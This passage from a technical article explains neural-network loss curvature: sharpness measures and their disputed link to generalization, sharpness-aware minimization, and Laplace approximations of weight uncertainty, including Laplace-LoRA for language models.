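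Even exact curvature gives little information about large perturbations. Meterez and colleagues tested how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate. Partway through training, they replaced the loss with the approximation and continued with the same optimizer. They used G as the curvature so that the approximation could not fall without limit. The table shows how long the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole training run. The test covered at most 10% of the run.

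| Start of approximation | Batch of 1 sequence | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 80% of the run | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 90% of the run | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |

The falling learning rate, which shortens the steps late in training, probably explains part of the improvement. Linearizing the network but keeping the true loss function usually stayed accurate for longer, so some of the early error came from approximating the loss function.

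Random noise can also move the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds. At σ = 0.035, a trace of 39,000 implies a rise in loss of 24 nats, while guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of about 11. When Chen and colleagues added this much noise to a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size, its loss rose by 4.4. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but the quadratic prediction is clearly far too high.

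The curvature at a single point can mislead over much shorter distances if the loss has fine ripples. Adding 0.001 sin(100x) to the bowl ½x² changes the loss by at most 0.001, but the curvature, which was 1 everywhere, now varies between −9 and 11. For a perturbation of a known length ε, it is safer to measure the loss at both ends of the step:

[L(θ + εv) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εv)] / ε²

Granziol and Juarev show that this equals an average of the curvature along the line between the two ends, weighted most heavily at the centre. Multiplying it by ½ε² gives the exact average rise in loss for steps of length ε in opposite directions along that line, even if the loss is not quadratic.

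## Sharpness scores and what they predict

Researchers also use curvature to predict generalization, which is how well a network performs on data outside its training set. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat minimum, a large connected region of weights where the error stays roughly constant. Around a sharp minimum, the loss rises steeply. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) still describes this flatness hypothesis as a prominent theory of generalization, but the evidence has become much more mixed.

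### Why flat minima might generalize better

The original argument is about description length, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber and to earlier work by Hinton and van Camp. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, one can record the weights less precisely without spoiling the fit. In the two-weight model with eigenvalues 4 and 0.0004, an extra loss of 0.02 lets θ₁ move by 0.1 either way and θ₂ by 10. If both weights lie between −50 and 50, recording θ₁ means choosing among 500 values, which takes about 9 bits, while choosing among only 5 takes about 2.3 bits for θ₂.

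There are few short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the data by luck. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has a chance of about 2⁻¹⁵² of getting 1,000 random examples right. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions of 100 bits, so the chance that any such bad classifier passes is at most 2⁻⁵². With 200 bits per description, the same calculation guarantees nothing. (PAC-Bayes bounds extend this reasoning to networks with noisy weights.)

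*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gave the hypothesis its best-known experimental support. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks to classify images or speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of 10% of the training data. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch versions scored 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower on test data. Their minima were also 9 to 220 times sharper. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

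However, a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in test accuracy. In a classifier of handwritten digits, large batches made the minimum about 170 times as sharp but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. In one classifier of photographs, they made the minimum 9 times as sharp and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also narrowed the accuracy gap with methods such as data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the examples, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

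The gap may have had a simpler cause, which is that networks trained with large batches received fewer weight updates. One pass through 50,000 images takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) explored this explanation, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adapting the number of updates can remove the gap completely.

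### Four sharpness scores

Most studies use one of four scores or a variant:

| Score | Definition | Value for small steps at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| λmax | largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H | |
| Trace | sum of the eigenvalues of H | |
| Average rise | mean of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) under Gaussian noise of size σ | ½σ² tr(H) |
| Worst rise | largest L(θ + δ) − L(θ) with \|δ\| ≤ ρ | ½ρ² λmax |

Keskar and colleagues used a variant of the worst rise. They let each weight θᵢ move by up to ε(|θᵢ| + 1) and divided the rise by 1 + L.

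λmax and the trace can rank two networks differently. If one network's Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 100 and another's has a thousand nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1, the first network is 100 times as sharp by λmax, but the second is ten times as sharp by the trace.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that these scores can differ enormously between networks that compute exactly the same function. Consider a network with one ReLU unit, w₂·max(0, w₁x), that should output 1 for the input x = 1. For positive weights its loss is

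L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss, and the two networks produce the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well. At any point with zero loss, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are w₁w₂. Its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and zero.

| Score | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| λmax and trace | 2 | 100.01 |
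| Average rise, σ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Worst rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

The last number is so high because a step of 0.1 can double w₂ or reduce it to zero, which makes the network's output zero. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling can make λmax and the trace arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

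The volume of the low-loss region fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite for every such minimum. In the example, the acceptable range of w₂ is proportional to 1/w₁, and the area under 1/w₁ is infinite. Later volume estimates avoid this by counting distant points less.

Curvature also depends on the units in which software stores the weights. If a program stored w₂/100 instead of w₂, the curvature along that coordinate would be 10,000 times as large.

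The scores in the table still correctly measure robustness to equal noise on every weight. The objection is to inferring generalization from sharpness, and it leaves open whether sharpness predicts generalization among the minima that training finds. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. A run that starts with equal positive weights therefore ends at (1, 1) and never gets near (10, 0.1).

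*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) offers another reply, that rescaling two layers can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make a sharp one arbitrarily flat. Here λmax cannot fall below 2, so one could compare functions by their flattest versions. This reply does not cover more general changes of coordinates, which Dinh and colleagues use to make a minimum either sharper or flatter.

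### Scores that scale with the weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures each weight's movement relative to its own size:

max [L(θ + δ) − L(θ)] over all δ with Σᵢ (δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

For small ρ at a minimum, this is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |θᵢ||θⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. In the example, every entry of that matrix is (w₁w₂)² = 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

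*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that rescaling individual weights does not change adaptive sharpness if the network's outputs stay the same. This covers the main symmetries of ReLU networks and of normalization layers, which standardize a network's internal signals. If the noise is scaled only by layer, rescaling single neurons can still change the score.

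Adaptive sharpness does not remove the effect of symmetries that mix weights instead of rescaling them. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, which should equal 1. The weights u = v = (1, 0) and u = v = (0.71, 0.71) give the same function, and λmax is 2 for both, but adaptive sharpness is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The query and key matrices in a transformer, the usual design for language models, have the same kind of symmetry because the network uses only their product.

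Adaptive sharpness also depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights in its last layer makes its probabilities more extreme without changing any predicted class, and both the loss and its curvature shrink towards zero. In a two-class model with a single weight w and input 1, the adaptive curvature is w²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right class. Doubling w from 5 to 10 lowers this curvature from 0.17 to 0.0045. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing the class scores by their standard deviation.

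Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues (2021), multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives the version for a classifier's last layer:

‖W‖² × average over x of [1 − Σ_y p(y | x)²] ‖φ(x)‖²,

where W contains the last layer's weights and φ(x) is the signal entering that layer. Despite its name, a lower value means a flatter minimum. Doubling φ and halving W leaves the score unchanged. But the factor in brackets approaches zero as the network becomes confident, so this score has the same weakness as adaptive sharpness.

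### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flatness helps generalization, one could train for it directly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Finding that maximum exactly would be too slow, so each step of SAM estimates it from the slope:

1. Calculate the gradient g at the current weights θ.
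2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ′ = θ + ρg/|g|.
3. Calculate the gradient g′ at θ′.
4. Go back to θ and update it with that gradient: θ ← θ − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² at the weights (2, 0.6), with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the gradient is (0.12, 0.40), so SAM's uphill move leads to about (2.03, 0.70). The gradient there is (0.29, 0.83), and applying it to the original weights gives (1.97, 0.52). The difference w₁² − w₂² falls from 3.64 to 3.62, whereas an ordinary gradient step leaves it almost unchanged. Over many steps, SAM moves the weights towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum.

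SAM has improved test accuracy on many tasks, but this doesn't prove that flatness was the cause, because SAM changes other properties of the solution too. Harwani lists earlier analyses in which SAM favoured solutions with small weights or small gradients. Kaur and colleagues (2022) found that SAM can lower λmax without improving generalization. SAM also seems to work best when it calculates the uphill move separately for small groups of examples, which flatness of the whole training loss doesn't obviously explain. Each SAM step also needs two gradients, so a fair comparison must give ordinary training about twice as many steps.

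### Large correlation studies

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on two sets of small images. They varied seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), and stopped each run at the same training loss. They then compared 40 measures with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error.

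Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. A high τ can be misleading if one setting affects both the measure and the generalization gap. In their data, a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would have τ = 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

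Measures based on sharpness did best overall, while many based on the size of the weights ranked networks in the wrong order. But these results are averages, which can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 similar measures across many separate training environments on the same two datasets. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On one of the datasets, some measures were still fairly reliable in 90% of environments.

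Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the tests to larger and more modern networks. One experiment used 56 vision transformers of the same design, trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training runs differed in weight decay, data augmentation and other settings. The sharpness score was the largest rise in loss when each weight could move by up to 0.2% of its own size, averaged over groups of 256 training images. Its rank correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, with or without the correction for confidence.

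The study also covered smaller image classifiers and pretrained image and language models after fine-tuning. Overall, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set. These results are evidence against sharpness as a general predictor, even after removing the effect of rescaling. They are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' success in using sharpness to predict generalization in small convolutional networks, because the same setting can help generalization in one experiment and harm it in another.

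### Flat networks that do not generalize

Correlations cannot show what happens when training makes a network flatter and changes little else. Harwani studied this question using grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to do well on new ones. The task was addition modulo 97 or 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by that number. Harwani trained small transformers with one or two layers on 30% of the possible pairs.

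None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. The table gives averages for the one-layer model and addition modulo 97, using ρ = 0.75 for SAM.

| Training | λmax | Accuracy on new pairs | Passes through the data before generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0017 | 26% | did not generalize |
| SAM only | 0.00004 | 36% | did not generalize |
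| Weight decay only | 0.16 | 99.9% | 11,169 |
| Both | 0.92 | 99.8% | 3,290 |

The networks that generalized were thousands of times sharper by λmax than the SAM-only networks. Part of this difference could come from scale, since weight decay keeps weights small. Harwani also reports λmax divided by the squared length of the weights, but removing the effect of scale requires multiplying by it instead, as adaptive sharpness does. Multiplying the averages for these runs still leaves the SAM-only networks thousands of times flatter than those trained with both methods.

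Confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. A network that has memorized its training examples can make extremely confident predictions on them, which makes the training loss look flat on every score Harwani used, including relative flatness. The experiment therefore shows that low curvature of the training loss is not enough for generalization, but a score corrected for confidence might give a different ranking.

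Combining SAM with weight decay made the one-layer networks generalize up to four times as early, or about twice as early when measured in gradient calculations. The two-layer networks generalized at most twice as early, so the extra gradient calculations cancelled the gain. The faster networks didn't end up flatter, and in 17 of the 18 one-layer comparisons, adding SAM to weight decay gave a higher average λmax, although the values varied greatly between runs.

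Harwani also constructs two ReLU networks to show that flatness can fail to distinguish memorizing from learning a rule. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one unit for each of the n training examples and outputs zero for everything else. The general network has one unit for each pattern of the first few numbers and is always right. At the same scale, the two networks' Hessians have exactly the same trace.

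With d = 20, n = 1,000 and units that respond to the first two numbers, both networks can have a trace of 22. The squared length of the weights is 382,000 for the memorizing network and 16 for the general one, so weight decay strongly favours the general network. By λmax, the memorizing network is flatter, at 0.022 compared with about 1, because its curvature is spread over a thousand separate units. In the general network, many examples share a unit and their curvatures add up.

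The construction also suggests why SAM can speed up the change. Near a minimum with curvature λ, gradient descent is stable if ηλ < 2. Under the approximation Harwani uses, SAM is stable only if ηλ(1 + γλ) < 2, where γ increases with ρ. With η = γ = 0.1, gradient descent is stable for λ < 20 and SAM for λ < 10. A memorizing solution with curvature between 10 and 20 would therefore trap gradient descent but not SAM.

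Extreme flatness can also mean that a network has learned very little. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, trained image classifiers with the largest steps for which gradient descent still converged. With squared-error loss and K classes, λmax cannot fall below 2/K. Some runs reached this bound early and stayed near saddle points, where the slope is almost zero but the loss is still high. Keeping the step size below K prevented this. The networks then passed through slightly sharper regions and reached lower training loss and better test accuracy.

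### Whether training seeks flat minima

Keskar and colleagues' explanation assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training on small random batches, prefers flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, test this assumption in a model that they can solve exactly. They start from an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate η approximately minimizes

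L(θ) + (η/4) × average of |g_B|²,

where g_B is the gradient on a random batch. Among minima with equal loss, SGD then prefers the one where the gradient fluctuates least between batches.

With squared-error loss, let sⱼ be the average squared length of the gradient of output j with respect to the weights, and let σⱼ² be the variance of the noise in that output's labels. If the noise is independent between outputs, then at a minimum

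- the trace of the Hessian is s₁ + s₂ + …
- the gradient fluctuation is proportional to σ₁²s₁ + σ₂²s₂ + …

Suppose one minimum has s = (2, 2) and another has s = (1, 10), so their traces are 4 and 11. If both outputs have noise variance 1, SGD is biased toward the first minimum, which is flatter. If the first output has noise variance 1 and the second has 0.01, the fluctuations are 2.02 at the first minimum and 1.1 at the second, so SGD is biased toward the second, sharper minimum.

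Xu and colleagues solve this problem for linear networks with any number of layers. The trace at the end of training does not depend on the starting weights, and it reaches its minimum only if the label noise is equal in all output directions. In a simple case with two outputs and very many layers, the final trace is (1 + r)²/(4r) times the minimum, where r is the ratio of the two noise levels. That is about 3 times the minimum when r is 10 and about 25 times when r is 100.

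In experiments with small nonlinear networks, including transformers, more unequal noise also led to sharper minima. Switching a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on all the data stopped the sharpening, as the theory predicts. The theory applies only to small learning rates and doesn't explain the edge of stability.

Xu and colleagues suggest that noise in language models is very unequal because a word like "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding of wider basins after small-batch training, since the minimum with the least fluctuation may still be flatter than one reached with large batches. We can't use the solved model to determine whether flatness improves generalization, because all its minima fit the same linear rule and make the same predictions.

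## The Laplace approximation

Researchers also use curvature to estimate uncertainty. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where it stays nearly flat. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the idea in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. The method requires no change to training, so researchers can apply it to a network that is already trained, even one they downloaded.

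### From curvature to a Gaussian

Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero that gives each weight a variance of 1/τ, where τ is the prior precision. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then

nL(θ) + ½τ|θ|².

Suppose that training has found a minimum θ₀ of this sum, which is a peak of the posterior. The slopes of the two terms cancel there, so the second-order expansion has no linear term. The second derivatives are nH for the first term and τI for the second, where I is the identity matrix. This gives

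−log p(θ | D) ≈ constant + ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀ(nH + τI)(θ − θ₀).

A distribution whose logarithm is quadratic in this way is a Gaussian with precision matrix nH + τI and covariance matrix Σ = (nH + τI)⁻¹. Along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ, the variance is 1/(nλ + τ).

The Laplace approximation is exact for the two-weight model because its loss is quadratic. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) gives a two-weight example where the approximation is not exact. A classifier with the score 5 tanh(wx + b) must learn to switch from one class to the other as x increases. The data almost rule out negative slopes w, so the true posterior is lopsided. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and gives some probability to negative slopes, which reverse the two classes.

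The formula can also fail when H has negative eigenvalues. With n = 50,000 and τ = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.001 gives a precision of −49, which no Gaussian can have. Most implementations therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, whose eigenvalues are never negative.

The Gaussian also provides an estimate of p(D), the probability of the data under the whole model:

log p(D) ≈ −nL(θ₀) − ½τ|θ₀|² − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + nλᵢ/τ).

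One can choose τ to maximize this quantity. The last term reduces it for every direction in which the data constrain the weights. With n = 50,000 and τ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 subtracts 4.3 nats and a flat one subtracts nothing. Raising τ makes this reduction smaller but increases the penalty on large weights. In *Laplace Redux*, a survey with a software library, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) also describe choosing τ by performance on held-out data, but note that this tends to leave the network overconfident on inputs unlike that data.

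### Making the matrix affordable

The full matrix has d² entries, so every practical version discards some of the correlations between weights. To see what those correlations do, suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both inputs are 1 in all 50,000 training examples. The data determine only the sum of the weights. With τ = 1 and noise of variance 1, the standard deviation is 0.004 for the sum and 1.4 for the difference θ₁ − θ₂. Each weight is very uncertain on its own, but an error in one almost exactly offsets the error in the other.

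The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, which treats all weights as independent. In the example, each weight gets a variance of 1/50,001, so the error bar for the new input (1, −1) is 0.006 instead of 1.4. MacKay advised against the diagonal form, although Daxberger and colleagues cite later work that found it usable in sufficiently deep networks.

**Kronecker-factored (KFAC).** For a single example, the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs a and the gradient g with respect to its outputs. KFAC averages the products of inputs and the products of gradients separately. The entry linking the weight from input j to output i with the weight from input l to output k is then

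(average of aⱼaₗ) × (average of gᵢgₖ), multiplied by n.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, KFAC stores 2 million numbers instead of 10¹². It drops all correlations between layers. Within a layer, it ignores any tendency for particular inputs to occur together with particular gradients.

**Low-rank.** This approximation keeps the k largest eigenvalues of the whole matrix and their eigenvectors, which can combine weights from different layers. It treats all other directions as flat, so their variance comes from the prior alone. If a direction with curvature 0.001 falls below the cut-off, its variance rises from 1/51 to 1.

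Another option is to calculate the full matrix for only some of the weights and hold the rest fixed. This ignores all uncertainty about the fixed weights, including the ways that changes in them could offset changes in the chosen weights. In the example, fixing θ₂ gives θ₁ a variance of 1/50,001, the same as in the diagonal version. Researchers often choose the last layer. With 512 inputs and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, so its matrix has about 26 million entries. For language models, they usually choose the weights of a small adapter.

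Daxberger and colleagues compared three structures in a small network that classifies images of clothing. The AUC in the table is the chance that the network is less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one.

| Structure | Accuracy | AUC for unfamiliar images | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 83.2% | 30 s |
| KFAC | 89.9% | 83.6% | 31 s |
| Full | 89.8% | 87.6% | 63 s |

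Keeping the correlations that KFAC discards made no difference to accuracy, but it helped the network recognize when images were unfamiliar. The example with two weights suggests why, since the uncertainty lost there was about an input unlike the training data.

### Why sampled networks fail

The obvious way to make predictions is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw and average the results, but in large networks this often gives very poor predictions.

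With n = 50,000 and τ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 has a variance of 1/5,001, so a draw typically moves about 0.014 along it. A flat direction keeps the prior's variance of 1. If there are a million flat directions, a draw lands about 1,000 units from the trained weights. A million weights with a typical size of 0.02 form a vector of length 20, so setting them all to zero would move the network 20 units. The draw moves it 50 times as far.

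A million flat directions is a reasonable assumption. With ten classes, each training image adds at most nine to the rank of G, so 50,000 images give G at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues. A network with 11 million weights therefore has more than 10 million exactly flat directions.

These directions are flat only close to the trained weights. In the earlier example, the ReLU network w₂·max(0, w₁x) is trained to output 1 at x = 1 and has its weights at (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) has zero curvature, so the Gaussian has a variance of 1 along it. A typical step of length 1 leads to (1.71, 0.29), where the output is 0.5. This raises the squared-error loss by 0.125 per example, or 6,250 nats over 50,000 examples, so the true posterior gives such weights practically no probability.

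A larger τ would shorten the steps, but it would also reduce the variance in the other directions. With a million flat directions, keeping draws within about 1 unit of the trained weights requires τ = 1,000,000. The variance in a direction with curvature 0.1 would then be about 200 times smaller than with τ = 1.

### Predicting with a linearized network

Immer and colleagues keep the Gaussian and change the network used for prediction. They replace f with its linear approximation around the trained weights:

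f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀).

The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of each output with respect to each weight, for the input x. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the outputs have a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x; θ₀) and covariance JΣJᵀ, which can be computed without sampling weights.

In the two-weight model with 100 examples and τ = 1, the input (2, 5) gives J = (2, 5), and JΣJᵀ = 4/401 + 25/1.04 ≈ 24. Its square root is 4.9, the standard deviation found earlier. For a classifier, the variance s² also has to affect the probabilities. One common formula for two classes divides the score by √(1 + πs²/8) before converting it into a probability. A score of 4 gives a probability of 98% if s² is near zero, but 77% if s² is 25.

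Immer and colleagues justify the change by noting that G is the exact curvature of the linearized model. The Gaussian built from G therefore describes uncertainty about that model, and using its samples in a different model is inconsistent. In the ReLU example, J is (1, 1) at x = 1, so a step of any length along (1, −1) leaves the linearized output at 1.

They tested both kinds of prediction on CIFAR-10, using the same KFAC approximation:

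| Prediction | Accuracy | Loss on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.605 |
| Sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 |
| Sampled weights with damping | 80.8% | 0.588 |
| Linearized network | 81.4% | 0.601 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy and a loss of 2.3, so sampling had destroyed most of what the network had learned. Linearizing fixed this but improved only slightly on the trained network alone. It helped more with recognizing unfamiliar images, raising the AUC from 79.2% to 84.3%.

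Earlier work added the prior to KFAC using a shortcut called damping. If the two factors have eigenvalues a and b, the correct precision is ab + τ, but damping uses (a + √τ)(b + √τ). For a = 1,000, b = 0 and τ = 1, the precision becomes 1,001 instead of 1. Damping therefore removes much of the uncertainty in flat directions, which keeps samples close to the trained weights. Immer and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers got good results from sampling.

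The linearized error bars don't measure robustness, because computing them involves running the real network only with its trained weights. They can look sensible even if the real network fails at most of the weights the Gaussian covers.

Linearization also takes a lot of computation when there are many outputs. For ten classes and 11 million weights, J has 110 million entries for every image. Linearization takes much less computation if the Gaussian covers only the last layer, and it is then exact because the scores are a linear function of that layer's weights.

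### Weights that compute the same function

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, attribute the failure of sampling to different weights that compute the same function. They call a change of weights a reparameterization if it leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged. In the ReLU example, such changes follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1. A Gaussian spreads along a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. In a linearized network, reparameterizations follow straight lines, whose directions are the flat directions of G.

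Their account predicts that sampling does less damage when fewer directions are flat. They tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights the same, and the fit improved. But more data also narrows the Gaussian in the directions that were not flat, so the test does not show that having fewer flat directions caused the improvement. Surplus weights also cannot be the whole explanation. Sampling fails for Immer and colleagues' tanh classifier, which has only two weights, because the true posterior is lopsided.

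The definition of a reparameterization also includes changes that alter the outputs on new inputs. A good uncertainty estimate has to keep these changes, and Miani and colleagues prove that the linearized prediction generally does.

Roy and colleagues propose a sampler that takes many small random steps and recalculates G after each one, so it can follow curves like w₁w₂ = 1. The linearized Laplace approximation corresponds to taking a single step. They report that the sampler consistently improved the fit while still using the real network for predictions, though the repeated curvature calculations require more computation.

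### Results on image and text classifiers

In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues argued that researchers had wrongly dismissed the Laplace approximation as computationally demanding, hard to implement and inaccurate. They recommended applying KFAC to the last layer of a trained network, which typically worked better than covering all the weights because it underfitted less. This required almost no more computation than an ordinary network, while ensembles, variational inference and Markov chain sampling required two to five times as much.

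The next table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from three other collections. Confidence is the predicted probability of the most likely class, and it should be low for these images.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace, full empirical Fisher | 55.7% | 92.4% |
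| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.4% | 94.0% |

Both Laplace versions made the network less confident about unfamiliar images but hardly any better at telling them apart from familiar ones. The ensemble did get better at telling them apart.

Daxberger and colleagues also tested five more realistic datasets, including tissue images from new hospitals and product reviews by new customers. The last-layer method gave better-calibrated probabilities than the trained networks alone. It did about as well as temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number chosen on held-out data. Temperature scaling uses no information about the weights, so matching it is weak evidence that the Gaussian describes the weights well.

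Knowing the steep directions helps when a network learns several tasks in turn. The Gaussian from one task becomes the prior for the next, which penalizes moving the weights in directions that mattered for earlier tasks but lets them move freely in flat directions. A network trained this way was still about 96% accurate after learning ten scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task.

More recent work has been less favourable. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling the posterior with Markov chains, cite a 2026 study in which this method outperformed the Laplace approximation on an image classifier with 11.2 million weights. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) applied a diagonal version of the approximation to the last layer of BERT-base, an older language model, and found only a modest effect on calibration.

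### Language-model adapters

LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA it adds to W₀. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In 2024, Adam Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fits a KFAC Gaussian to A and B after fine-tuning and predicts with a linearized network.

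The adapter also has flat directions, because replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A, for any invertible 8-by-8 matrix R, leaves the product BA unchanged. This gives 64 flat directions for each adapted matrix. Linearization handles them as it does in the ReLU example.

Memory is a problem even at this size. In the example, one KFAC factor for A has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, 512 times as many as A. Laplace-LoRA therefore compresses the factors to a lower rank, as *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Laplace-LoRA also has to calculate gradients for every question. This is manageable for a few answer options, but for free text, J would need a row for every token in the vocabulary.

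In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared Laplace-LoRA with eight other approaches, including one of their own. Their benchmark covers Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and image-and-text models with 2 to 8 billion. These are the sizes of the frozen models, and the Gaussian covers only the adapters. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, on three sets of science questions.

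| Model and test | Fine-tuning alone | Laplace-LoRA | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ARC-Easy | 16.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 billion, ARC-Challenge | 36.3 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.6 billion, OpenBookQA | 20.9 | 12.2 | 5.6 |
| 1.7 billion, ARC-Easy | 8.4 | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 billion, ARC-Challenge | 20.0 | 18.3 | 6.4 |
| 1.7 billion, OpenBookQA | 10.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Laplace-LoRA usually reduced the error, but temperature scaling did better in five of the six cases. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, Laplace-LoRA nearly doubled the error, even though it lowered the loss from 0.83 to 0.40. It probably removed the model's extreme confidence in some wrong answers but made it underconfident in many right ones.

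Samplawski and colleagues also found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. It did better in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model that answered questions about medical scans. When they added heavy noise to the scans, the model was much less confident in its wrong answers with Laplace-LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, although temperature scaling was again competitive.

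Researchers still use Laplace-LoRA as a baseline, for example in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same KFAC approximation to a fixed copy of a language model, without adapters.

Uncertainty estimates are most useful when training data are scarce, but that is also when the curvature estimate behind every version of the Laplace approximation is least reliable. When Samplawski and colleagues increased the training set for an 8-billion-parameter model from 160 to 10,234 examples, the Bayesian methods lost their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. In a test that started with ten labelled examples and used each method's uncertainty to choose more, Laplace-LoRA did worse than the other Bayesian methods. Samplawski and colleagues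 suspect that it estimated the Hessian poorly from so few examples.

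## Variational inference and PAC-Bayes bounds

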